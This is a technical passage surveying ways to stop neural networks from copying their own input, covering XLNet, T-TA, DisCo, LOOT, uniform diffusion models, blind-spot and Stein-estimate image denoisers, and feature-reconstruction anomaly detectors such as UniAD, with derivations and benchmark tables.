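*XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) blocks the paths inside the network and leaves the input intact. It draws a random order for each training text and predicts each token from those that come earlier in that order. The tokens keep their original positions in the text, so the earlier ones can lie on either side of the predicted token.

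One state per token is not enough, because the state used to predict a token must exclude that token, while the state that helps to predict later tokens must include it. XLNet therefore has two states at each position. The content state includes the token. The query state starts from a learned vector that is the same at every position, and receives only its own position and the content states of tokens earlier in the prediction order.

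Suppose the order is B, C, A. The content state at B depends on B, and the one at C depends on B and C. The query state at A attends to both content states and predicts A. Position A also has a content state that contains A, but neither B nor C attends to it, so A cannot reach the query state through them. The content and query states have separate residual connections, so A does not reach the query state that way either.

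Computing two states could double the work, and a later paper on a translation model cites this as a drawback. In practice, Yang and colleagues predict only about the last sixth of the tokens in each order, because training converged slowly when the network had to predict tokens with little context. The other tokens need no query state, which saves most of the extra computation. But then only about 17% of the tokens provide a training signal, hardly more than in BERT.

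With the same training data, the large version of XLNet scored 77.4% on a set of school reading-comprehension questions, and BERT scored 75.1%. Part of the difference comes from XLNet's underlying network, Transformer-XL. In smaller models, BERT scored 64.3%, Transformer-XL trained with masked prediction scored 65.0%, and XLNet scored 66.7%. BERT's masking already prevents most copying, so these results compare two ways of blocking it and don't show how much either improves on a model that copies.

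After pretraining, Yang and colleagues discard the query states and use the content states as an ordinary transformer. The finished model has paths from each input to its own output, but these are harmless in tasks whose targets are absent from the input.

### Keys and values without context

The leak through neighbouring positions depends on position 1 attending to the updated state of position 2. Two papers from 2020 cut the path there. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning*, call their model T-TA and the method input isolation. It works as follows:

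1. In every layer, the keys and values come from the original tokens and their positions, never from updated states.
2. The state that supplies the query starts from the position alone.
3. A diagonal mask stops each position from attending to itself.
4. The residual connection adds only the previous query state.

Position 1 attends to the same B and C in both layers, but its query in the second layer reflects what it received in the first. The state at position 2 contains A, but no other position attends to that state. This closes all three leaks at any depth.

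The drawback is that no position can use what another has computed. In a sentence about the bank of a river, an ordinary transformer can combine "bank" with "river" at one position and then pass the result to others. In T-TA, every position whose output depends on which kind of bank is meant has to compute this from the original words.

Shin and colleagues compared a three-layer T-TA with a masked model of the same size and with the standard 12-layer BERT on three tests. Two of the tests used the language model to help choose among 50 candidate transcripts or translations. The third used it to score how similar two sentences are, without any training for that task.

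| Test | T-TA | Masked model, same size | BERT, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in noisy recordings, word error rate (lower is better) | 12.38% | 12.41% | 12.46% |
| German to English, BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 28.83 | 28.76 | 29.31 |
| Sentence similarity, correlation with human scores × 100 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 54.2 |

For a 20-word sentence in the similarity task, T-TA took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 125 for the masked model, because T-TA needs only one pass. It was 6.35 times as fast as the masked model when choosing between candidates. T-TA also learned from every token, which may explain some of its advantage on sentence similarity. All the models trained for this comparison were small, so the results provide little evidence of how much the restriction harms a deep network.

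They also gave BERT the candidate transcripts with no words masked. The error rate was 13.15%, almost the same as the 13.14% without a language model. Shin and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which puts little emphasis on visible tokens. Copying may be another reason. By the calculation above, if the network has learned to copy visible words, it gives good and bad transcripts similar scores.

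*Non-autoregressive Machine Translation with Disentangled Context Transformer* (Kasai, Cross and colleagues, 2020) removes the same path in a translation model named DisCo. Like T-TA, DisCo takes its keys and values from the original words in every layer. Unlike T-TA, it predicts each word from a random selection of the others, drawn separately for each position.

DisCo produces a whole translation at once and then revises it over several rounds. When both models used the same ten-round procedure, DisCo scored 27.06 BLEU from English to German, and a masked model scored 27.39. From English to Chinese, with more training data, DisCo scored 34.51 and the masked model scored 34.24. Kasai and colleagues say that keys and values without context reduce the model's capacity, but the effect seems small here. A different procedure, which revises every word using those the model was more confident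 about, reached 27.34 for German in an average of 4.82 rounds.

Revising all the words at the same time, each from all the others, lowered the German score on validation data from 25.60 to 20.72. If "Hong Kong" and "New York" both fit, one word may change to match the old version of the other, which gives "Hong York". Removing the path makes each output a proper prediction of one word given the rest, but such predictions can't all be accepted together.

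### A test for leaks

A path is easy to overlook in a real program, so the design needs a test as well as a proof. As with the thermometers, the designer can change one input, hold the others fixed and check whether the output at that position changes. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (Zalouk, Counathe and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition, which requires the network to assign every possible token the same probability at position i for any two inputs that differ only at that position.

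In practice, the designer can test a network like this:

1. Switch off dropout and any other randomness, so that two runs on the same input agree.
2. Run the network on one input and record output i.
3. Change input i, run the network again and compare.
4. Repeat this for every position, with several different inputs and replacement values.
5. Change one of the other inputs and check that output i does move, because a network that ignores its whole input would also pass.

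A difference larger than rounding error proves that there is a path. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since another input might reveal a path. The test is best run before training, with random weights, because a trained network may use a leak only on unusual examples. Every layer needs random weights, because some designs start the last layer of each block at zero, which hides any leak through that block until training begins.

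The test also has to run through all of the network's layers. In the three-token example with equal attention weights, increasing the value of A by 1 doesn't change the output at position 1 after one layer but raises it by 0.5 after two.

### The same choice in recent language models

Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with only mask tokens and replacing them with words over many steps, often several at a time. The usual versions never revise a word once they have placed it, and their training loss covers only the masked positions. If the loss also covered the visible words, the network could copy them from the input.

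Zalouk and colleagues wanted to score every word and also let the model correct its mistakes. Their network, LOOT, has three sets of states. Each forward state depends on the token at its position and everything to its left, and each backward state depends on the token at its position and everything to its right. Each output state attends to the forward states on its left and the backward states on its right. If the input is A, B, C, the output state at position 2 receives A from the forward state at position 1 and C from the backward state at position 3. No other position attends to an output state, so B cannot reach the output at position 2 indirectly, and in general no output depends on the token at its own position.

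The guarantee also makes the loss vary less from one training example to the next, without changing its expected value. If a fifth of the tokens are masked, the usual loss includes only those tokens and weights each by five to make up for the rest. In LOOT, the prediction at a position is the same whether or not its own token is masked, so the loss can include every token once.

The results show separately how much the architecture hurts performance and how much the loss improves it. Performance is measured by perplexity on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict, so lower is better. The training runs differed between the two text lengths, so only results in the same column are comparable.

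| Network | Tokens scored | Texts of 128 tokens | Texts of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | masked only | 35.23 | 25.19 |
| LOOT | masked only | 37.40 | 29.63 |
| LOOT | all | 34.51 | 26.83 |

With the same loss, blocking the paths raises perplexity by 2.2 on short texts and 4.4 on long ones. Scoring every token lowers perplexity by 2.9 on short texts and 2.8 on long ones, so it makes up for the blocking only on short texts. Zalouk and colleagues do not know why blocking raises perplexity more on long texts. One possible reason is that, under the rule for hidden units, the forward and backward states can't combine words from both sides of a position, so only the output state can. In shorter runs on another dataset, attending to both sides in every layer gave a perplexity of 36.23, while combining the two sides only at the end gave 41.07.

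A pass through LOOT takes 2.24 times as much arithmetic as a pass through an ordinary transformer of the same size. But it predicts every visible word from all the others, which would take an ordinary model a separate pass for each word. LOOT uses these predictions to rewrite a quarter of the words at a time, which limits the "Hong York" problem. Zalouk and colleagues scored the generated text with MAUVE, which measures how closely text resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. LOOT scored 0.408 after 256 passes, while an earlier method that masks words again and replaces them scored 0.348 after 2,048. Without the corrections LOOT scored 0.010, so its advantage in generation comes from revising words.

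Deschenaux, Tran and Gulcehre (2025), in *Partition Generative Modeling*, took a simpler approach. They split the tokens into two groups that cannot attend to each other, and the network predicts each group from the other. Every token provides a training signal, but no prediction can use the other tokens in its own group. In Zalouk and colleagues' comparison, this model had almost the same perplexity as LOOT on short texts (31.04 against 31.02) and slightly better perplexity on long texts (26.57 against 26.83). It cannot efficiently revise tokens already in place, but it does not have to process mask tokens when generating. Deschenaux and colleagues report that it generates text at least five times as fast as a standard masked diffusion model.

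XLNet's two states are also still used. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 and 2026 that use them in models that can generate words in any order, and describes the two states as apparently necessary for competitive results.

Other designers leave the paths open. Uniform diffusion models corrupt text with random words instead of mask tokens, so the network receives a word at every position, but some are wrong. Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues (2026) proved in *Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited* that a common training loss for these models is lowest when each prediction ignores the word at its own position. This loss leaves no copying at the optimum, unlike the penalties in earlier sections, which usually left some. An architecture like LOOT's could enforce the same result, but Gourevitch and colleagues cite evidence that such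 networks are harder to train on text and perform worse, so they use ordinary attention and rely on training. The amount an output changes when its own input changes then shows how far the network is from the optimum.

A complete prediction should take the visible word into account, since it is often correct. Gourevitch and colleagues give an exact formula for adding this evidence afterwards. If a share α of the words is uncorrupted and the vocabulary has K tokens, the probability of the visible word is multiplied by

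1 + Kα/(1 − α),

and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. For α = 0.5 and K = 30,000 the factor is 30,001, the same as for the visible words that BERT scores. The formula sets the right amount of copying without any need to learn it, but only if the network's own prediction ignores the visible word. If some of the copy remains, the formula counts the same evidence twice.

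## What does image denoising show about penalties and blind spots?

In a noisy photograph every pixel is visible but slightly wrong, like the words that a uniform diffusion model receives. A denoiser usually learns from pairs of noisy and clean images, but in microscopy and medical imaging clean images are often impossible to get. If the same noisy image is both input and target, the network can reach zero loss by copying its input, which removes no noise.

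Researchers have tried both penalties and architectural changes to prevent identity copying in image denoising, often on the same images. They can also add noise to clean images and measure the true error, which the training loss does not show.

### Where the reward for copying comes from

Write the noisy image as y = x + n, where x is the clean image and n is noise with mean zero and variance σ² at each of N pixels. The network's output is f(y). Since f(y) − y equals (f(y) − x) − n, the average loss is

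E‖f(y) − y‖² = E‖f(y) − x‖² + Nσ² − 2E⟨f(y) − x, n⟩.

The first term is the true error and the second is a constant. The third is the cross term, where the angle brackets mean multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. For an exact copy, f(y) − x is the noise itself, so the three terms are Nσ², Nσ² and −2Nσ², and they add up to zero only because of the cross term.

Batson and Royer (2019) proved in *Noise2Self* that the cross term vanishes if each output ignores its own pixel and the noise has mean zero and is independent from pixel to pixel. For a fixed clean image, the output at pixel i varies only with the noise at other pixels, which is independent of nᵢ. The average of the output times nᵢ is therefore the product of their averages, which is zero because nᵢ has mean zero. The loss is then the true error plus the constant Nσ², so among networks whose outputs ignore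 their own pixels, the one that best predicts the noisy image is also the best denoiser. It outputs the average clean value of each pixel given the noisy values of all the others.

The same result helps with much simpler methods, such as a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a disc around it, at a radius the user has to choose. When Batson and Royer compared the filtered image with the noisy one, the mismatch grew steadily with the radius, so minimising it would mean hardly filtering at all. When they left the centre pixel out of the disc, both the mismatch and the true error were lowest at a radius of 3.

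### Stein's estimate puts a price on copying

A blind spot makes the cross term zero. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, named after the statistician Charles Stein, leaves the path open and calculates the term instead. If the noise is Gaussian and independent across pixels, the average of fᵢ(y)·nᵢ equals σ² times the average of ∂fᵢ/∂yᵢ, the derivative that measures copying. In the per-pixel form that *SUREMap* (2020) gives, the estimate of the true error is

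(1/N)‖f(y) − y‖² − σ² + 2σ²·(1/N)Σ ∂fᵢ/∂yᵢ.

An exact copy has a fit of zero and a derivative of 1 at every pixel, so its score is 0 − σ² + 2σ² = σ². This equals its true error, because the copy keeps all the noise. With a blind spot, the derivatives are zero, so the score is the fit minus σ², as derived above.

The estimate does not push copying to zero. Take the two-weight example again, with a clean pixel x = z + e, where the other pixels reveal z and the remainder e has variance s². The network outputs a·y + (1 − a)·z. Stein's estimate is then

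(1 − a)²(s² + σ²) − σ² + 2σ²a,

which is lowest at a = s²/(s² + σ²), the same weight as with clean targets. But the designer has to know σ², and a wrong value can do more damage than a blind spot. With s² = 0.25 and a true noise variance of 1, the results are:

| Noise variance the designer assumes | Copying weight a | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
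| 1.25 (same result as a blind spot) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1 |

*UNSURE* (Tachella, Davies and Jacques, 2024) found a similar sensitivity in magnetic resonance imaging. Quality is given as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB). An increase of 1 dB means about 21% less squared error, and an increase of 3 dB means half as much. A network trained with Stein's estimate reached only 28.05 dB when the assumed noise level was 0.05 and the true level was 0.03, compared with 36.63 dB for training on clean images.

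### Hiding pixels during training

Krull, Buchholz and Jug (2018), in *Noise2Void*, introduced the term "blind-spot network" but built the blind spot into the training data instead of the network. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut a patch of 64 × 64 pixels from a noisy image.
2. Choose 64 of its pixels, spread out to avoid clusters.
3. Replace each with the value of a randomly chosen pixel nearby.
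4. Train an ordinary network to output the original noisy values, and count the error only at those 64 pixels.

After training, the network receives the image with no pixels replaced. As in BERT, the architecture blocks no paths, and training still slightly rewards copying.

The reward for copying remains because the random choice of a nearby pixel can pick the pixel itself, leaving it unchanged. Batson and Royer calculated that with replacements from an r × r neighbourhood, the trained output could contain a 1/r² share of the noisy pixel, or 4% for a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. In principle, a network could copy far more. A replaced pixel has an exact duplicate nearby and an untouched one usually does not, so a network that could detect duplicates would learn to copy every pixel without one, which in use would be nearly all of them. Batson and Royer doubted that a convolutional network could learn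 to detect duplicates, and suggested excluding the centre pixel from the random choice.

They trained their own networks with pixels replaced by random values, which carry no information about the originals. Even so, applying the trained network to the untouched image worked about 0.5 dB better than hiding each pixel before predicting it. The centre pixel evidently helped, although using it had never reduced the training loss.

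Xie, Wang and Ji (2020), in *Noise2Same*, measured how far such networks still depend on the pixel they are meant to ignore. They replaced 0.01% of the pixels in a test image with random values and recorded the average squared change in the outputs at those positions. For comparison they included a network with a built-in blind spot:

| How training hides the pixel | Dependence on own pixel (× 10⁻³) | PSNR |
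|---|---|---|
| Random values, standard deviation 0.2 | 4.3 | 26.14 dB |
| Random values, standard deviation 0.5 | 10.9 | 26.83 dB |
| Random values, standard deviation 1.0 | 1.6 | 26.98 dB |
| Random pixel from a 5 × 5 neighbourhood | 18.3 | 27.71 dB |
| Built-in blind spot | 0.1 | 27.15 dB |

The last figure is not exactly zero because the test changes several pixels at once, and each can affect the output at the others. Hiding pixels in training left much more dependence, and the amount varied with the replacement method and the dataset. But the network with the most dependence removed noise best.

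### A blind spot in the architecture

*High-Quality Self-Supervised Deep Image Denoising* (Laine, Karras and colleagues, 2019) removes every path from an input pixel to the output at the same position. The network has four branches, one for each direction. In the upward branch, every filter covers only the current row and the rows above it, so a feature never depends on anything below its own row, however many layers there are. The branch then shifts its features down by one pixel, which excludes the current row as well. Combining the four branches lets each output depend on the whole surrounding image except its own pixel. The final layers process each position separately, so they cannot reintroduce that pixel.

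Shrinking and enlarging the image inside the network would open another path for information. Averaging a 2 × 2 block and then copying the average to all four positions moves information in every direction within the block, including downwards. Laine and colleagues prevented this by adding another one-pixel shift before each averaging step.

When the blind spot is built into the architecture, every pixel can count towards the loss. Noise2Void, which hides pixels during training, computes the loss on only 64 of the 4,096 pixels in a patch. Laine and colleagues estimated that training with hidden pixels would need at least 20 to 100 times as much computation to match their network. They extrapolated this figure because a training run ten times as long still fell short.

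Ignoring the centre pixel has a large cost. On colour photographs with Gaussian noise, the blind-spot network alone did worse than CBM3D, an older method that involves no training:

| Method | Average PSNR on three test sets |
|---|---|
| Blind spot alone | 29.62 dB |
| CBM3D | 30.96 dB |
| Blind spot, with the noisy pixel added back afterwards | 31.57 dB |
| Same basic network trained on clean images | 31.60 dB |

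To add the pixel back, Laine and colleagues had the network output a variance v along with its prediction μ. For a single colour channel with Gaussian noise, the best combination is

(σ²·μ + v·y)/(v + σ²).

This is the same two-weight formula, but v varies by pixel, so the noisy pixel gets more weight in fine texture than on a smooth wall. Adding the noisy pixel back made the results nearly as good as those from training on clean images, even when the network had to estimate σ itself.

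The method requires a known type of noise, such as Gaussian noise or the random counts of a light sensor. The network can also misestimate the noise level, which lowered the PSNR by 13 dB on one clip-art image. Like the correction for uniform diffusion models, adding the noisy pixel back requires a prediction that does not depend on the noisy value at all. When Laine and colleagues trained with hidden pixels instead, Noise2Void's replacements worked better for the plain prediction, but random colours worked better once they added the noisy pixel back. This is probably because Noise2Void's method lets some of the pixel's value leak into the prediction.

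### A penalty in place of the blind spot

If the noise is of unknown or mixed type, the formula for adding the pixel back does not apply. Xie and colleagues designed Noise2Same for this case. The network processes each image twice, once complete and once with some pixels replaced. The loss is

average of (f(y) − y)² + λ·(root-mean-square change in the outputs at the replaced pixels).

The first part of the loss rewards copying and the second penalises it, because a copied pixel changes when its input does. Xie and colleagues proved that with λ = 2, on images scaled to a variance of 1, this loss is never lower than the true error plus the noise variance. The proof does not require a blind spot, but it still assumes that the noise is independent across pixels.

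| Method | Photographs, mixed noise | Chinese characters, mixed noise | Grey photographs, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in blind spot alone | 20.89 dB | 10.70 dB | 27.15 dB |
| Noise2Void | 21.36 dB | 13.72 dB | 27.71 dB |
| Noise2Self, random values | 20.38 dB | 13.94 dB | 26.98 dB |
| Noise2Same | 22.26 dB | 14.38 dB | 27.95 dB |
| Built-in blind spot, noisy pixel added back | not applicable | not applicable | 28.84 dB |
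| Trained on clean images | 23.39 dB | 15.66 dB | 29.06 dB |

Noise2Same beat the plain blind spot on all three collections, but where the noise type was known, the blind spot with the pixel added back did better than Noise2Same.

The theory does not fully explain why Noise2Same did better than a blind spot. In the two-weight example, its penalty is proportional to |a|, and the default λ = 2 always reduces copying to exactly zero, even though some copying would lower the true error. A small increase in a lowers the first part of the loss at a rate of 2(s² + σ²), which is at most 2 when the total variance is 1, while the penalty rises at a rate of at least 2 if the replacement values are random with mean zero. Xie and colleagues mention that other values of λ sometimes worked better, which may account for part of the gain. For Gaussian noise of known strength, they derived a weight of 2σ,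 so weaker noise allows more copying. In tests on the Chinese characters, the best weights were close to this value.

### A blind spot on average

Tachella and colleagues described blind spots and Stein's estimate as different conditions on the derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂yᵢ. A blind spot requires all of them to be zero for every possible image. Stein's estimate does not constrain them, but it needs the noise variance. Their method, UNSURE, requires only that the derivatives average to zero over all pixels and images.

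To enforce this, they replace σ² in Stein's estimate with an adjustable number η:

E‖f(y) − y‖² + 2η·E Σ ∂fᵢ/∂yᵢ.

Training alternates between changing the weights to lower this loss and changing η to raise it. η goes up when the average derivative is positive, which increases the penalty on copying, and goes down when it is negative. The sum of derivatives would be slow to compute exactly, so it is estimated by adding a small random pattern to the image and measuring how far the output moves along with that pattern. This takes one extra pass through the network per step.

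To see what the looser condition gains, suppose that 10% of an image is fine texture and the rest is plain background. The other pixels predict the background perfectly but leave a variance of s² = σ² unexplained in the texture. The best derivative is then 0.5 in the texture and 0 in the background.

| Method | Derivative in texture | Derivative in background | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1.000σ² |
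| Blind spot | 0 | 0 | 0.100σ² |
| UNSURE | 0.474 | −0.053 | 0.053σ² |
| Stein's estimate with the correct σ² | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050σ² |

UNSURE copies nearly as much of the texture as it should and offsets this with slightly negative derivatives in the background. The blind spot has twice the error of the best method.

In general, if the lowest possible error per pixel is m, Tachella and colleagues proved that UNSURE's error is m/(1 − m/σ²). Not knowing the noise level therefore adds little error when a good denoiser can remove most of the noise. When they applied the correction to an existing denoiser on natural photographs, the denoiser lost less than 1 dB at most noise levels. UNSURE loses its advantage over a blind spot if the best derivative is the same everywhere, because equal derivatives that average zero must all be zero. In the two-weight example, m is 0.2 and σ² is 1, so the formula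 gives 0.25, the same as the blind spot's error. The worst case is an image whose pixels are independent Gaussian values. UNSURE cannot distinguish such an image from noise, so it outputs zero everywhere.

On the magnetic resonance images, UNSURE reached 35.73 dB without knowing the noise level. A method that predicts some of the measurements from the others, similar to a blind spot, reached 33.25 dB.

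### When neighbouring pixels share their noise

The proof for blind spots assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Suppose the noise at neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.8, and the image is a plain grey wall. A network that outputs the correct grey has no true error and a loss of σ² per pixel. By adding 0.8 of one neighbour's noise to the output, it can reduce the loss to 0.36σ², but the true error rises from zero to 0.64σ². The output still does not depend on its own pixel, as the architecture guarantees, but the network learns to reproduce much of that pixel's noise because the neighbour carries it too.

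Krull and colleagues saw this in practice. When they added noise with a faint checkerboard pattern to a photograph, their network removed the independent part of the noise and left the checkerboard clearly visible. In real microscope images, the network also brought out stripes caused by the imaging system.

Ordinary digital photographs have the same problem. Each point on a camera sensor usually records one colour, and the camera's software fills in the other two from nearby points, which spreads the noise between them. Tachella and colleagues imitated such noise by blurring Gaussian noise over 3 × 3 pixels:

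| Method | What it assumes about the noise | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise2Void | independent across pixels | 19.09 dB |
| UNSURE | independent across pixels | 23.62 dB |
| UNSURE | correlated within 5 × 5 pixels | 27.38 dB |
| UNSURE | correlated within 3 × 3 pixels (correct) | 28.72 dB |
| Stein's estimate | exact correlations known | 29.77 dB |
| Trained on clean images | nothing | 29.91 dB |

Stein's estimate can handle correlated noise because its penalty extends to other pixels. It adds 2Σᵢⱼ·∂fᵢ/∂yⱼ for every pair of pixels, where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of their noise, instead of 2σ² times each output's derivative with respect to its own pixel. The loss therefore also penalises a network for reading noise from neighbouring pixels. UNSURE learns the covariances during training and needs only an upper limit on their range. Performance fell by 1.3 dB when the limit was too high and by 5.1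 dB when it was too low.

### Larger blind spots for real photographs

Designers of blind-spot networks can also hide a pixel's neighbours. But the nearest pixels, whose noise is most similar to the hidden pixel's, are the best guide to its value. One common method splits the photograph into small images, each made of pixels several positions apart in the original, so that adjacent pixels in the small images share little noise. Narrow spacing leaves the noise correlated, but wider spacing destroys fine detail.

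*Next-Scale Prediction* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) eased this conflict by using different resolutions for input and target. It divides the photograph into blocks of 5 × 5 pixels. The input takes one pixel from each block, and the target is a 2 × 2 patch of other pixels from the same block. The network predicts each patch without access to the input pixel from that patch's block, so it works from widely spaced pixels but still learns to produce finer detail. On a standard set of smartphone photographs, its PSNR was 0.44 dB higher than that of an earlier method with nearly the same underlying network.

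*TM-BSN* (Park, Oh and Cho, 2026) keeps the full resolution and changes the shape of the blind spot. Cameras give closer points more weight when filling in colours, so the shared noise forms a diamond around each pixel. The method sets part of each filter to zero so that each branch's receptive field grows as a triangle, then shifts the features by s pixels and combines four rotated branches. This leaves a diamond-shaped hole whose size depends on s. The best value during training was s = 5. At s = 4, the visible pixels still shared enough noise for the network to reproduce the noisy input, and the PSNR dropped sharply. At s = 6 or 7, the network did not copy the noise but lost useful neighbours.

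Transformers add another way for a hidden pixel's value to reach its own prediction. Li, Zhang and Zuo (2024), in *Rethinking Transformer-Based Blind-Spot Network for Self-Supervised Image Denoising*, built a network called TBSN whose first layer leaves out the centre of a 3 × 3 filter, so each feature comes only from neighbouring pixels. An attention mask lets later layers combine only positions an even number of steps apart in both directions. Because the first step is odd in at least one direction and all later steps are even, the total displacement can never be zero, and a pixel's value cannot return to its own position.

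TBSN also uses channel attention, which rescales each feature channel (one of the parallel maps that a layer computes) using a summary of the whole image. When the network shrinks the image, it moves neighbouring positions into separate channels, so mixing channels can mix positions and reveal the hidden pixel. Li and colleagues found this leak when there were more channels than positions, and they divided the channels into small groups to prevent it. Grouping reduces the leak, but the hidden pixel can still affect the output because each summary includes every position. TBSN's blind spot therefore depends partly on training, though its designers describe it as a property of the architecture.

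Park and colleagues compared these networks on smartphone photographs (SIDD) and on photographs from consumer cameras (DND). For DND, the first four methods trained on the noisy test photographs themselves:

| Method | SIDD validation | DND |
|---|---|---|
| AP-BSN, a blind-spot network from 2022 | 35.76 dB | 38.09 dB |
| TBSN | 37.71 dB | 39.08 dB |
| TM-BSN | 37.31 dB | 38.54 dB |
| TM-BSN, distilled | 38.08 dB | 39.41 dB |
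| Restormer, trained on clean images | 39.93 dB | 40.03 dB |

The best result without clean images comes from a network that has no blind spot. Park and colleagues first trained TM-BSN, then ran it with five blind spots of different sizes and used the outputs as targets for an ordinary small network. This second network receives the whole noisy image, including the centre pixels. This is safe because its targets are mostly denoised values, which a copy of the input would not match, although some noisy pixels were put back at random to restore detail. The small network is also about 19 times as fast as TM-BSN.

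*Blind-Spot Guided Diffusion for Self-supervised Real-World Denoising* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines the two kinds of network. It uses a blind-spot branch to guide an ordinary diffusion model, because a blind-spot network alone loses local detail. Networks trained on clean photographs still denoise more accurately. On the smartphone images, the distilled TM-BSN has about 50% more squared error than Restormer, one such network.

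## Do noise and masking stop copying in anomaly detection?

Some anomaly detectors learn to reconstruct normal samples and use the reconstruction error on a new item as its anomaly score. A network that copies its input reproduces defects, just as it reproduces the noise in a photograph. If it reproduces the scratch on a bottle, that bottle scores as low as a flawless one.

Most current detectors reconstruct features instead of pixels. A frozen network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, turns the image into a grid of tokens, each describing one patch, and a second network learns to reproduce these tokens. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, which is 50% for guessing. Pixel-level AUROC compares pixels instead of whole images and measures how well the detector locates defects.

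### Falling loss, falling detection

MVTec-AD, a standard test collection, covers 15 categories of products and materials, such as bottles, cables and carpet. It has 3,629 normal images for training, and 467 normal and 1,258 defective images for testing. Researchers used to train one network per category. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) trained one network for all 15 categories and measured detection every ten passes through the data.

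The researchers tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. In all three, the loss on normal samples kept falling, while detection rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, though the drop was smallest for the transformer. When they converted the reconstructed features back into images, the defects were still there. When they trained the fully connected network separately for each category, detection kept improving as the loss fell. The network trained on all categories had a lower loss but much worse detection.

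The linear layer trained on three thermometer readings similarly lost its ability to reveal a fault. You et al. attribute the difference between one category and 15 to the difficulty of the intended task. Learning what normal products look like is harder for 15 categories than for one, but copying works equally well for any number. This agrees with the two-weight formula, which predicts more copying when the intended task is harder.

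A designer would normally not see detection get worse, because measuring it requires labelled defects, and the method is meant for cases with few or none. Going by the loss alone, the designer would keep training. The test for leaks, which changes one token of a normal image, would reveal the copying without real defects.

### UniAD's three measures

You and colleagues' detector, UniAD, is a transformer with four encoder and four decoder layers. It has three measures against copying:

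1. **Learned queries.** Every decoder layer receives a learned query for each position, which is the same for all images. An ordinary transformer decoder of this type uses such queries only in its first layer.
2. **Neighbour-masked attention.** No position can attend to itself or to the others in the 7 × 7 square around it, on a grid of 14 × 14.
3. **Feature jittering.** Training adds Gaussian noise to every token, and the network has to output the clean features.

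The noise is heavy. Its standard deviation is α‖f‖/C, where f is the token, C is the number of values in it and α is 20. The token's root-mean-square value is ‖f‖/√C, so the noise's standard deviation is α/√C times that, or 1.25 times for 256 values.

The reason for the queries comes from an analysis of a single layer. Fully connected and convolutional layers can both learn to copy. An attention layer with a learned query q outputs

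softmax(q·xᵀ/√C)·x,

which is a copy only if each position attends to itself alone. You and colleagues argue that q would have to resemble the tokens for this to happen, and that a query learned from normal samples will not resemble a defect. But their transformer also adds learned position vectors in its attention layers. A query could use these to find its own position and copy whatever is there, which may be why the transformer with queries still lost some of its detection ability.

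With one network for all 15 categories, UniAD raised the best detection score from 88.1% to 96.5% and the best localisation score from 89.5% to 96.8%. The 88.1% came from DRAEM, which trains on artificial defects. With a separate network for each category, DRAEM reached 98.0% in detection and UniAD 96.6%, so UniAD's advantage over DRAEM is specific to the shared network.

### Noise and masking in the same system

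You and colleagues also tested the measures in different combinations:

| Queries | Neighbour mask | Noise | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 69.5% | 79.4% |
| first decoder layer | no | no | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| first decoder layer | no | yes | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| first decoder layer | yes | no | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| first decoder layer | yes | yes | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| every decoder layer | no | no | 95.0% | 96.5% |
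| every decoder layer | no | yes | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| every decoder layer | yes | no | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| every decoder layer | yes | yes | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Leaving out the queries altogether lowers the detection score by 18.1 points and the localisation score by 13.4. With queries in the first layer only, noise adds 7.4 points to detection, the mask adds 8.5, and the two together add 8.6. Noise and the mask therefore seem to solve mostly the same problem, and the mask solves slightly more of it. Repeating the queries in every layer also adds 7.4 points, and noise alone then no longer helps. Over five runs, the full system's detection score had a standard deviation of 0.08 points, so the mask's one-point advantage over noise is probably real.

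No row in the table has noise or a mask without queries, so the table cannot show whether either would fix the network that scored 69.5%. The queries alone are not a reliable remedy. You et al. tried six ways of connecting them within each decoder layer, without noise or a mask, and detection ranged from 77.9% to 95.0%. Three of the six did worse than the ordinary transformer.

Masking improved detection only when the mask also covered a token's neighbours. With the other two measures in place, detection was 94.9% with no mask and 94.6% with a mask that hid only the token itself, the counterpart of the zero-diagonal constraint in EASE. It rose to 96.4% when the mask covered 5 × 5 tokens and 96.5% for 7 × 7, then fell slightly to 96.3% for 9 × 9. The frozen network computes neighbouring tokens from overlapping parts of the image, so a token's neighbours contain much of the same information,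 as neighbouring pixels do when they share their noise.

### The path that the mask leaves open

UniAD's encoder is a standard transformer apart from the mask, so its residual connections carry each token past the mask, and every position in the encoder's output still holds its own token. With the mask only in the encoder, the decoder can read that token directly, and detection is 95.8% instead of 96.5%.

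With masks in the decoder as well, a position can no longer attend to its own encoder state. The decoder's residual connections do not carry the token either, because they start from the learned queries. But the token can still return through the encoder state of a distant position that attended to it, so UniAD's mask makes copying harder without blocking it. An exact copy of the whole image is difficult to learn this way, because each distant state has only 256 values to hold other tokens as well as its own.

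He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, made the same criticism of UniAD and changed where the output comes from. Their network, RLR, has a set of learned reference tokens that are the same for every image. The input supplies only the queries, and the output is a weighted mixture of reference tokens. A residual connection around the attention layer would add the input back, so they removed it. The results on MVTec-AD show the effect of that step separately:

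| What attention combines | Residual connection around attention | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
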